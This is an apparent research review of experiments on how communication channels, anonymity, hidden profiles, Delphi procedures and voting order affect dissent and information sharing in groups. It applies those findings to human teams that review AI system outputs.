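In their final experiment, every team member was a real person. The researchers put 197 students in 50 teams, most with four members. The teams used live chat or email and had 45 minutes to rank three companies. Screen names showed each person's preferred company, so everyone could see who was in the minority. The researchers counted the questions that majority members asked about the minority's view, and scored the ranking from 0 to 6. A score of 5 or 6 meant the team had put the best company first.

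| | Public messages only | Secret messages also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the majority, live chat | 4.09 | 7.53 |
| Questions from the majority, email | 1.44 | 4.13 |
| Decision score, live chat | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| Decision score, email | 0.92 | 2.67 |

Majority members asked more questions in both media when secret messages were possible. Decisions also improved overall, and nearly all of the improvement came from the email teams. However, the evidence that the effect differed between the two media was weak (p = 0.079). Even the best average was far below 5, so many teams still failed to use what their best-informed member knew.

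The option to send secret messages did not lead the dissenters themselves to mention more facts or repeat them more often. It also did not work by giving them a safe place to find allies, since only about 12% of participants used secret messages and majority members started 80% of the secret conversations. Dissenters voiced the same amount of dissent, but it had more influence on the decision. In the 1997 experiment, people voiced more dissent in the anonymous channel than in a meeting, but it had less influence. A channel's effect on how much dissent people voice therefore does not reliably predict its effect on how much that dissent influences the decision.

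Every channel in this last experiment was text, so it didn't test whether any of them matched a face-to-face meeting. It does show that treating "computer discussion" as one thing can be misleading. With public messages only, the email teams scored 0.92 and the chat teams 2.55.

### Why the reviews disagree

*Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making* (Baltes, Dickson and colleagues, 2002) is a meta-analysis of research comparing face-to-face and computer groups. The computer groups were less effective, took longer and were less satisfied. Anonymity, time limits, group size and the type of task all affected these differences.

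Fjermestad (2004), in *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, covered 145 experiments and was more favourable to computer discussion than Baltes and colleagues. He concluded that group support systems improve decision quality, depth of analysis and equality of participation. However, only 29.2% of the comparisons favoured the computer groups, and the most common result was no difference. That share rose to 46.4% for decision tasks in groups whose members contributed at different times. Face-to-face groups reached more consensus and needed less time. Fjermestad reports higher satisfaction in one place and no difference in another. Rains's 2005 meta-analysis, which concentrated on how members influence one another, was also more favourable than that of Baltes and colleagues.

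The reviews partly measured different things. A group can participate more equally and still make a worse decision, so computers can do better in a review of participation while meetings do better in a review of effectiveness. Fjermestad's percentages also show how often computers did better, but not by how much. A few large losses could outweigh many small gains in an average but barely change these percentages. The software also differed, as some group support systems offer voting or tools for organising ideas, which a plain chat window lacks.

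Time limits are another likely reason. Groups that type exchange fewer remarks in a given period, so a short deadline puts them at a disadvantage. *Relational Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication* lists inconsistent time limits and researchers' neglect of nonverbal behaviour in the face-to-face groups among the reasons earlier results are hard to compare.

A further problem for oversight is what these studies treat as success. Two older experiments found that computer groups were less likely to agree than face-to-face groups. In *Experiments in Group Decision Making* (Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff, 1986), their decisions were just as good. In *A Study of Collaborative Group Work With and Without Computer-Based Support*, computer-supported groups also took longer and participated more equally. Swaab and colleagues gave teams that failed to agree a score of 0, which was lower than the score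 for the worst wrong ranking. That makes sense for a board that has to recommend a purchase. But if reviewers can't agree whether a medical answer is dangerous, a deadlock may be the right outcome, because someone can then hold the answer back and look again. A channel that preserves objections could therefore look ineffective in this literature.

### From student groups to AI review

The findings apply best to teams of people who discuss an AI system's output among themselves, because such a team can have a majority, a senior member and a lone objector, as the experimental groups did. A reviewer who chats with the AI alone has no human majority to persuade. Majority members may resist a dissenter because they don't want to back down in front of colleagues. An AI system has no obvious equivalent of that motive, although it may still defend its answer. Even if the AI doesn't change its answer,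 the reviewer's objection may influence another person who decides whether to use the output.

Most participants were students who had no reason to work together again. Kiesler and colleagues found similar results with friends and strangers and extended their work to adult managers, so the pattern is not limited to undergraduates who have just met. But unlike professional reviewers, none of these people risked a contract or a promotion by objecting, so anonymity could be more valuable to reviewers. Reviewers also get to know one another, and might recognise the author of an unsigned comment by its style.

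The dissenters in the hidden-profile tasks also had an unusual advantage because the researchers had given them the facts that proved them right. A reviewer who only senses that an answer is wrong has much less to write. If even well-supported arguments lose influence in text, vague unease probably fares worse, but these experiments did not test that.

The difference in software is the hardest to allow for. The early groups typed at terminals, without photographs, reactions or video. Kiesler and colleagues expected the gap between computer and face-to-face discussion to shrink once people could add a voice channel, because they would get more feedback. Swaab and colleagues built a public chat with optional private messages, which is the closest of these set-ups to current office tools, but they compared it with email, not a video call.

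## Hidden-profile experiments: who mentions what only they know

In the hidden-profile tasks described so far, the researchers gave one dissenter the facts that proved her right. In the original version of the task, each member knows a few facts that the others don't, usually too few to change her own mind, and the group can find the best option only by pooling these facts. Reviewers are in the same position when each has noticed a different minor problem with an AI answer.

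### Three reviewers and one AI answer

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system how to get a deposit back, and Ann, Bob and Carol review the answer. All three know that it is clearly written and gives the right deadline. Only Ann knows that the form it recommends is out of date, only Bob knows that it leaves out a step for people in shared houses, and only Carol knows that the helpline it lists has closed. Every fact counts equally, and each reviewer approves the answer if they know more facts in its favour than against it.

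| | Ann | Bob | Carol | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in favour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Facts against | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdict | Approve | Approve | Approve | Reject |

If the reviewers fill in separate forms with space only for a verdict, the answer passes by three votes to none. No voting rule would reject it, because nobody voted against it. Adding a space for known problems would reveal all three problems, as long as the reviewers listed them.

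### Why shared facts come up more often

A discussion should solve the problem, but Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argued that it often won't. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that several people know has more chances of coming up. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. A fact held by k members then comes up with probability

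1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k of them leave it out. With p = 0.3, a group of four will mention a fact that all of them know 76% of the time, and a fact that only one of them knows 30% of the time.

Even if nobody is afraid to speak, each point in the answer's favour has a 66% chance of coming up in Ann, Bob and Carol's discussion, while each problem has a 30% chance. Somebody would mention at least one problem in 66% of such discussions, but all three problems would come up in fewer than 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

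A channel that makes everyone more forthcoming narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If p rises to 0.5, a group of four mentions a fact known to all its members 94% of the time and a fact known to one member 50% of the time. Adding reviewers makes shared facts more likely to come up, but not a fact that only one of them knows.

The formula assumes that people are equally likely to mention each fact they know. Stasser and Titus expected a second bias, toward facts that support the option a person already prefers. Such facts come to mind more easily, and people in a debate tend to argue for their own side. Ann favours approval, so she may be less likely to bring up the outdated form than to praise the clear writing.

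### The student caucus

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. Candidates B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad. In 18 groups every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, although the members together had every fact. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

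A warning was not enough to prevent this. The researchers had told all the students that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

Discussion also failed to correct the students' first impressions. In some groups, the descriptions made B look best to everyone. Before the discussion, 61% of these students preferred B, and afterwards 75% did. They could have told one another about B's bad points, since each had read a different one. Their recall did improve after the discussion, but mostly for the winner's good points, which most of them had already read.

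Stasser and Titus had hoped that disagreement would make groups search harder, so in the remaining groups they gave two members descriptions that favoured B and two members descriptions that favoured C. These groups chose A no more often than the groups where everyone's information favoured B (12% compared with 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant). The seven groups that chose A all included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

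### Disagreement before the discussion

Two decades later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested disagreement again with a better method in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Students in groups of three chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each student saw only three of the best candidate's strengths and all three weaknesses, while seeing all four strengths and only two weaknesses for each of the others. The researchers asked every student for a favourite and used the answers to form the groups, so they knew which groups disagreed. The results cover 135 groups.

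| Members' favourites before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, one prefers another wrong candidate | 28% |
| All three prefer different wrong candidates | 25% |
| Two prefer the same wrong candidate, one prefers the best | 65% |
| Two prefer different wrong candidates, one prefers the best | 59% |
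| Comparison groups in which every member had all the facts | 100% |

Disagreement helped groups choose the best candidate even when no member favored that candidate at first, although the evidence for this is not strong (26% against 7%, p = 0.044). Having an advocate for the best candidate helped much more. Whether the group split two to one or three ways made little difference.

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. One of the groups that began in agreement mentioned no facts, because its members named their favourites, found that they matched and stopped. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making the discussion longer and more intense, which brought out more about the best candidate. It did much less to change the balance between shared and unshared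 facts. Across all the groups with a hidden profile, members mentioned 79% of the facts that everyone knew and 55% of those that only one person knew.

The results from groups with an advocate call for some caution because the researchers couldn't control who would favour the best candidate, so they did not assign students to groups entirely at random. The students who saw through the misleading descriptions may have been better at the task in other ways.

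When reviewers who can only accept or reject an output disagree, at least one of them has the right verdict, even if her reasons are poor. The groups with an advocate are therefore the better comparison for this kind of review, and 38% of them still made the wrong choice. The groups whose members all preferred wrong candidates are more like reviewers choosing among several AI answers. In either kind of review, a channel that shows everyone the first verdict before they form their own could remove the disagreement that keeps a discussion going.

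### An unmentioned fact need not be a withheld objection

Researchers who use hidden profiles count the facts that groups mention, but a missing fact is usually not a suppressed objection. When all three students preferred the same wrong candidate, none of them had an objection to withhold. A student who didn't mention that candidate's weakness might have forgotten it, since the groups worked from memory, or thought it too small to matter. Similarly, Ann leaves out the outdated form because she thinks the answer is good enough. She might have formed an objection if Bob and Carol had told her what they knew.

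Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found no significant difference between majority and minority members in how many facts they introduced or how often they repeated them. A lone advocate for the best candidate does have an objection to the majority's choice, so she would have contributed less than the others if being outnumbered silenced people. As in the earlier experiments, though, these students had little to lose by objecting.

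Anonymity does little for a reviewer who doesn't realise that her fact matters. She needs a reason to mention it, such as being asked what she knows that the others may not. Knowing her colleagues may also help. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups of three to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when the critical clues were unshared. Strangers tended to combine their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Crowdworkers who have never met may therefore struggle to find a flaw that none of them can see alone.

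Groups may also overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested this idea in a murder-mystery experiment. If the idea is correct, reviewers would probably pool facts more readily when checking a deadline than when judging whether an answer is too flattering.

### Meetings, chat and email

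Experiments have reached conflicting results on whether typing helps people share information that only they have. *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making* (Dennis, 1996) found that groups using meeting software exchanged more information than groups that talked, but did not make better decisions. *Information Suppression and Status Persistence in Group Decision-Making* (Hollingshead, 1996) studied groups in which one member held the critical information, and found that discussion by computer suppressed the exchange of information.

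The instructions given to a group can change how face-to-face and computer discussions compare. In *Information, Influence and Technology in Group Decision-Making*, groups of three chose a company to invest in, either face to face or over a computer network. Some had to pick the best company and others had to rank them all. Most groups missed the best one, but those that ranked the companies face to face were the most likely to find it. Ranking may help because a group can't rank a company without discussing it at least briefly. A review form that asks reviewers to rank several AI answers might help similarly, though in this experiment the advantage appeared in face-to-face groups.

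*A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* (Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues, 2011) combined 94 studies covering 5,596 groups. It separated "uniqueness", how far a team shares facts that only some members had at the start, from "openness", how freely it shares information of any kind, including what everyone already knows. Earlier reviews had mixed the two together. It also separated channels that resemble a meeting, such as video calls, phone calls and instant messaging, from less immediate ones such as email and shared databases.

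The table gives their corrected correlations. A positive number means that the first channel in the row had more sharing.

| Comparison | Unique facts | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, phone or video against face to face | −0.13 (11 studies) | 0.25 (17 studies) |
| Email or databases against face to face | 0.43 (6 studies) | 0.19 (10 studies) |
| Email or databases against chat, phone or video | 0.10 (1 study) | −0.42 (3 studies) |

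Email-like channels helped groups bring up unique facts, while chat and calls did not differ clearly from meetings. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues also conclude that virtual communication hinders openness, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from the three studies (79 groups in total) that compared email-like channels with chat and calls. Neither kind of channel was clearly less open than a meeting.

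A channel can still bring out more unique facts while reducing discussion overall. Email is slow to write and leaves a record, so people have less reason to repeat what everyone has read. They also have time to check their notes and notice what the others haven't mentioned. Suppose five reviewers make 60 factual remarks in a meeting, 10 of them new to their colleagues. By email they make only 30, but 15 are new.

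It isn't obvious that the email discussion is better. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. That favours email. However, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found that this pattern depends on the channel:

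- In face-to-face teams, performance had a stronger correlation with sharing unique facts (0.43) than with openness (0.28).
- In virtual teams the order was reversed, at 0.33 for unique facts and 0.46 for openness.

Their explanation is that people who work through a screen have few other ways to build trust, so talk that seems redundant helps them more. A reviewer may need that trust before taking a colleague's unfamiliar fact seriously. But these are correlations, and teams that are already doing well may simply talk more. Also, only four studies measured the sharing of unique facts in virtual teams.

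Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, covered 65 studies that used this kind of task and found that the medium affected neither the pooling of unique information nor the quality of decisions. This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues also found no clear difference from face-to-face teams in unique facts when they combined all the virtual channels (0.14, 90% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.35), because a benefit specific to email disappears in an average that includes chat.

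The evidence gives teams reviewing AI outputs no reason to expect a group chat to bring out more unshared facts than a meeting. A slower written channel might bring out more, particularly if reviewers write their notes before reading anyone else's.

### An AI system that asks people to speak

If people don't think to mention what they know, a facilitator could ask them. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this with 281 groups of five people. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each person's information favoured Myloria, but the full set of 30 facts favoured Eldoron.

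Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a human facilitator, another recruited participant and not a professional. The rest had OpenAI's GPT-4o as their facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator received any facts about the cities. Their job was to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The single message had no clear effect. The AI facilitator seems to have helped by drawing out quiet members. It addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. In 61% of its groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups with no help.

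The AI facilitator did not improve decisions. Eldoron, the best city, won in 23% of the groups with the facilitator and 31% of the groups with no help, a difference small enough to be chance. Alsobay and colleagues also calculated what each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its members mentioned. By that rule, 63% of the groups with the facilitator would have picked Eldoron. So in many groups, members mentioned enough facts to identify the best city, but the group still chose another. The groups' choices followed the facts about Myloria, the early favourite, more closely than the facts about Eldoron.

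The experiments on minority arguments showed the same gap between voicing a point and influencing the decision, but here there was no lone dissenter to ignore. A review team that adopted such a facilitator might list more problems and still approve the same outputs. It would probably also need a rule for using the list, such as requiring someone to answer every listed problem before approval.

### An AI system as a team member

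An AI system can also contribute facts of its own. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) adapted the airline-pilot task for 81 teams of German students, who talked face to face. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and Alex, a chatbot that had all the facts about the candidates and was built on the older model GPT-3.5. In the remaining teams, two people worked with a version of Alex that had only the third person's share of the facts and, based on those facts, recommended a wrong candidate. The students did not know how much information Alex had.

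| Team | Unshared facts mentioned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 39% | 28% |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 79% | 68% |
| Two people and an AI with some of the facts | 58% | 29% |

Both versions of Alex increased the sharing of unshared facts, but only the fully informed one improved decisions. Much of that improvement probably came from teams following its advice, since 79% of them chose the candidate it recommended. This version had in effect solved the hidden profile before the discussion began, which makes it a poor model for oversight, because an AI system that reliably knew everything relevant would need little review.

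The partly informed Alex is closer to a system whose work people must check. It had true facts that nobody else on the team knew, but its recommendation was wrong. Teams with this version consulted it at length and discussed its facts more than other unshared facts, but they trusted it less than other teams trusted the fully informed version. Zercher and colleagues suggest that the students were suspicious because no one else could confirm what it told them. Eight of the teams with the partly informed version chose correctly, and each included someone who had preferred the best candidate beforehand.

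Most teams with the partly informed Alex rejected its bad recommendation, with only 41% choosing the candidate it recommended. But only 29% chose the best candidate, so some teams rejected the recommendation and picked a different wrong candidate. Reviewers who only have to stop a flawed output could therefore do better than the 29% suggests, but correcting the output is harder because they must also work out the right answer, which most of these teams failed to do.

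## Delphi panels and expert committees

Delphi is a method of consulting experts without a meeting. The experts answer written questionnaires anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds an organiser sends them a summary of the group's answers. According to *The Delphi Technique*, a chapter on the method's uses, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began developing it in the early 1950s and first applied it to military questions.

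Unlike Delphi panels, expert committees meet. Some have changed their procedures on a known date, so researchers can compare how members spoke and voted before and after the change. These members were professionals judging real cases, so they are more like AI reviewers than the students in most group experiments are.

### A Delphi study, round by round

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, reported an early trial, which aimed for the most reliable consensus a group of experts could reach. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, explained a version with four questionnaires. Suppose a panel uses it to estimate what percentage of an AI system's medical answers contain a serious error:

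1. Each expert sends the organiser an estimate.
2. The organiser reports the median and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the estimates. Experts may revise their answers, and those who stay outside the range explain why.
3. The organiser sends a new summary along with these explanations, without names. Experts revise again, and those who reject the outliers' arguments can say why.
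4. Everyone reads the counterarguments and gives a final estimate. The median of these is the panel's answer.

A Delphi panel removes several of the pressures of a meeting. Nobody speaks first, a senior expert can't frown at a junior one, and someone who changes her mind doesn't have to back down in front of colleagues. But a dissenter can still see from the summary of estimates that most of the panel disagrees with her. If the middle half of the estimates runs from 6% to 10% and she answered 30%, she knows that most of the others gave a much lower figure.

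The procedure also makes agreeing less work than dissenting. An expert inside the range can keep her answer, while one outside it has to change hers or defend it in writing. Asking for a defence may bring out a fact that nobody would have mentioned in a meeting, but a tired reviewer might prefer to change her answer.

Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that both normative and informational pressures toward consensus remain in Delphi. For example, anonymous answers can still show confidence, and Bolger and Wright warn that panellists may treat this as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

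### Convergence without learning

Suppose five reviewers estimate the error rate, and after each round everyone moves halfway toward the median. The numbers are invented.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Dan | Eve | Median | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 30% | 8% | 26 points |
| Round 2 | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 19% | 8% | 13 points |
| Round 3 | 7% | 7.5% | 8% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 8% | 6.5 points |

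If the true rate is 8%, the reviewers' average error has fallen from 6 points to 1.5. But suppose the true rate is 28%, because many answers cite sources that don't exist and only Eve tried to open them. Then the average error has risen from 17.2 points to 19.1, and Eve, the only reviewer who was nearly right, has given up most of her objection. The table is the same in both cases, so someone who sees only the estimates can't tell whether the reviewers have become more or less accurate.

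The panel's official answer hasn't changed either. In a panel with an odd number of members, the median stays the same as long as people move toward it without crossing it. Deferring to the median makes the panel look more certain without making its answer any more or less accurate. The answer can improve only if someone crosses the median, and seeing the median gives them no reason to. They need to see Eve's evidence or reconsider the question themselves.

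Comparing separate panels is more informative. Pier (2017) describes an experiment in which several panels discussed and scored the same grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. After discussion, reviewers within a panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another. If discussion had mainly helped reviewers recognise the merits of each application, the panels should have moved closer together. Part of the explanation was "score calibration talk", in which reviewers discuss how to use the scoring scale. Each panel seems to have settled on its own standard. Reviewers of AI outputs could do the same with a label such as "mostly accurate", and their agreement would then be weak evidence about the outputs.

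### Does Delphi improve accuracy?

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that the spread of opinion narrowed with every round in most of RAND's experiments. Researchers have argued ever since about what this means. *Delphi Critique*, an early attack on the method, described the resulting agreement as "manipulated group suggestion". Woudenberg's 1991 review, *An Evaluation of Delphi*, also attributed the consensus mainly to pressure to conform to the statistics that panellists received, and found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements.

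Rowe and Wright were more favourable in their 1999 review. They compared Delphi with two alternatives:

- Averaging the answers of people who never communicate. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties.
- Ordinary group discussion. Delphi was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties.

These tallies favour Delphi, but they don't show how large its advantage was. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and cautioned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs a good deal from the original method. A panel can become more accurate on average while some members abandon correct answers, so the tallies don't rule out the conformity that worried Woudenberg.

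A more recent experiment, *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, tested a simplified Delphi. Participants answered multiple-choice questions over several rounds and saw only a summary of the group's answers, without names or arguments. The summary substantially influenced their answers, even though they were paid in a way that encouraged them to admit ignorance. The questions had objectively correct answers, so the task resembled checking a deadline or a calculation.

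### Statistics or reasons

The organiser of a Delphi study decides what feedback the panellists receive. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) lists the options as individual estimates, summary statistics or a set of arguments. Each gives a panellist different grounds for changing her mind. If Ann sees only the median, she learns only that others disagree with her. If she also reads that Eve tried to open the sources and found many missing, she can try opening a few herself.

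Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, advise organisers to send the average or median together with every panellist's reasons. In the four-questionnaire version, by contrast, only the outliers have to explain their estimates. Carol may have reached 8% by checking a hundred answers or by guessing, and nobody will know which unless the organiser asks for her reasons too.

People may still not judge written reasons on their merits. A reader who sees four similar explanations and one different one knows which view is in the minority. An organiser could send the reasons first and hold back the count until everyone has replied to them.

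People sometimes change their answers after feedback for reasons other than learning or conformity. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) studied people helping to decide which outcomes medical trials should measure. It found that they changed their scores partly because they had time to reflect, and partly because seeing other people's scores led them to consider the question from someone else's position. A doctor might raise her score for fatigue once she sees how much it matters to patients. Considering someone else's position is a good reason to change a judgement about priorities, but a poor reason to change one about whether a source exists.

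### Delphi studies that look for disagreement

Murray Turoff, a computer scientist, designed the policy Delphi for questions with no single right answer. He and Harold Linstone edited *The Delphi Method*, a handbook that includes his account of the method. A policy Delphi is meant to bring out the strongest opposing views on an issue, and the panel doesn't need to agree at the end.

Panellists rate each proposal's desirability and feasibility separately, and also rate the importance of each issue and their confidence in each argument. The usual scales have four points and no neutral middle. If ratings split, the organiser asks both sides for their assumptions and sends these to the panel. Two people may reject the same proposal for different reasons, one because they think it would do harm and the other because they think it would be impossible to carry out.

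AI review often raises questions of this kind. Suppose half a panel thinks a chatbot should refuse to discuss drug doses, and the other half thinks refusing would endanger people who will take the drug anyway. A conventional Delphi would push them toward a middle rating, such as "somewhat acceptable", that neither side believes. A policy Delphi would record both positions and the assumptions behind them, but somebody would still have to decide what the chatbot should do, and could ignore one of the positions.

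### Drug committees stop voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult cases involving drugs and medical devices. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the usual meeting as a day-long public session in which about 11 committee members discuss the FDA's questions and then vote on some of them. Members used to vote aloud, one after another. In the summer of 2007, the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, at first by raised hands and later by buttons. Members then stated their votes for the record and explained them only after the count.

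The FDA worried that early voters were influencing later ones in front of "a passionate public". Its critics suspected that this conformity favoured drug companies. The reform changed the order in which members answered, but they still had to announce their votes, and nobody seems to have proposed a secret ballot.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old procedure and 29% under the new one. The difference could arise without copying, for instance if the later drugs were more controversial, so Newham and Midjord built a model to separate copying from other causes.

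In the model, each member has some private evidence about the drug, and some members also take account of the votes before theirs. Newham and Midjord use the simultaneous votes to help measure how much members agree when they can't see one another's answers, and the exact order of votes under the old procedure to see how much earlier votes add to that agreement. They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that earlier votes led members to go against their own evidence in about 9% of the votes cast in turn, or about one vote per question on a committee of 11. Temporary members were more likely to be influenced than regular ones (55% against 38%).

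Members in the model treat earlier votes as evidence, as in an informational cascade, so a member who follows those votes is not necessarily withholding an objection. In the real meetings, members also heard earlier voters explain their decisions, so some of what the model counts as copying may have been persuasion by a good argument.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a smaller study, examined divided votes on the committee for heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the vote was sequential or simultaneous. Copying doesn't easily explain this, because later members who mostly copied earlier ones should have ended up in the majority. But the study left out unanimous votes, and therefore the questions on which copying was most complete.

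### The voting rule may change the discussion

Markou and Chan, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, propose a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. A member who expects to hear her colleagues vote first can wait for their votes to learn what they think. If everyone will vote at once, she has to ask them during the discussion.

They analysed 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the reform, unanimity fell from 45% to 26% of questions, or from 44.5% to 32.1% after they adjusted for differences in products, questions and committees. Discussions also became more varied, as measured by how widely the words in each transcript were spread when software placed words with similar meanings close together. Members addressed more of their questions to one another (9.9%, up from 8.0%) and shared speaking time more equally.

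They estimate that the broader discussions account for just over half of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect, which could reflect copying, was nearly as large but not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with both explanations. *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, an article from Goizueta Business School at Chan's university, nevertheless more or less concludes that copying didn't matter.

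Markou and Chan also checked what happened to new drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious warning that the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| Outcome after approval | Members voted in turn | Members voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received a first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
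| Already had a boxed warning, which the FDA later strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended about the same share of drugs in both periods, so they hadn't simply become stricter. However, after Markou and Chan adjusted for later drugs' shorter time on the market, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The table shows that the share of drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval rose from 39% to 53%, which may also help explain that fall. Better committee discussions may have identified those risks earlier, but the FDA's own staff may also have become more cautious after Vioxx's manufacturer withdrew the painkiller in 2004.

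The main weakness of this evidence is that every committee was supposed to change at the same time, leaving no comparison group. The FDA also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period. Markou and Chan adjusted for members' financial interests and got similar results using only the three years on either side of the reform, so a slow trend is less likely to be the cause. They couldn't rule out another sudden change in 2007. The device committee in the seating study had also voted simultaneously at some meetings before the reform, so the date doesn't separate the two procedures perfectly.

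### The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. In 1993 its chair, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that its meetings would become "nearly unproductive" if it released transcripts, because members would stop airing tentative ideas. The committee compromised by publishing the transcripts after five years, according to LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017).

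Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members concerned about their careers would voice less dissent in public than in private. They compared the three years before and after the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee decided to publish transcripts of its meetings, and found that members became less inclined to disagree with the chair. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publication, because the economy and Greenspan's reputation were also changing. If the chair's proposals became easier to agree with, dissent would have fallen even without published transcripts.

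To separate the effect of publication from that of changes in the economy, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2015), in *Greater transparency at the Fed*, compared newer members with experienced ones. Publication should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to build, while a change in the economy should affect both groups. The researchers used software to identify the topics discussed and found that members came to meetings better informed but that the debate became "sterile". In later work they judged that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

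The LSE article disputes that the quality of deliberation declined. The disagreement depends partly on what each team measured, because a member can give reasons and treat colleagues with respect without challenging the chair. The transcripts also leave out anything members said to one another beforehand. If publication led members to settle their differences privately, they would still voice the same objections, but recorded dissent would fall and readers of the transcripts wouldn't learn what the objections were.

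### Grant panels move to the telephone

*Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* (Gallo, Carpenter and Glisson, 2013) compared about 1,600 applications to a research programme that moved its review panels from meeting rooms to conference calls and changed little else. The data covered two years of each format. Average scores, the spread of scores and agreement between reviewers were much the same, and the only notable difference was how long panels talked. A 2015 follow-up by Carpenter and colleagues found that discussion generally shifted scores only slightly, and even less by telephone than in person.

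Reviewers may have left some objections unspoken because the calls were shorter, but there is little sign of this in the scores. If talking by telephone had made dissenters keep quiet and go along with the others, scores within a panel should have become more alike. Differences in applications and reviewers from year to year could have hidden a small effect. Reviewers can also keep a harsh score without explaining it, so a panel could have missed a dissenter's reasons even if her score didn't change.

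Moving these reviews to the telephone changed less than moving them to typed chat would have. Reviewers could still hear hesitation or irritation in one another's voices, and each still gave a score. The evidence therefore applies better to teams that review AI outputs on calls than to teams that use chat.

### What the cases imply for AI review

Reviewers should submit a verdict before seeing anyone else's. If Markou and Chan are right about the discussions, the organiser should also announce this rule in advance, because it works partly by giving people a reason to question one another. A team could discuss an output without stating verdicts, vote simultaneously, and then explain the votes.

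Simultaneous voting doesn't protect reviewers from an opinion they have all read beforehand. In Newham and Midjord's data, committee members were 14 percentage points less likely to vote "yes" when the FDA's reviewer had been unfavourable than when the reviewer had been neutral, and 18 points more likely when the reviewer had been favourable. Members and the FDA's reviewer were looking at the same trials, so they may have reached the same conclusions independently. But an AI system's proposed label also reaches every reviewer before the vote, and simultaneous voting would not remove its influence. To remove it, the organiser would have to collect at least some verdicts before showing the label.

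The drug committees had more divided votes after the reform, even though every member's name stayed on the record. So a team may get more dissent by changing the order of answers, without the loss of credibility that anonymity can bring. But the committee members were outside experts with secure jobs elsewhere. A contractor whose client built the AI system has more to fear from a public "no", and she may still need anonymity from the client.

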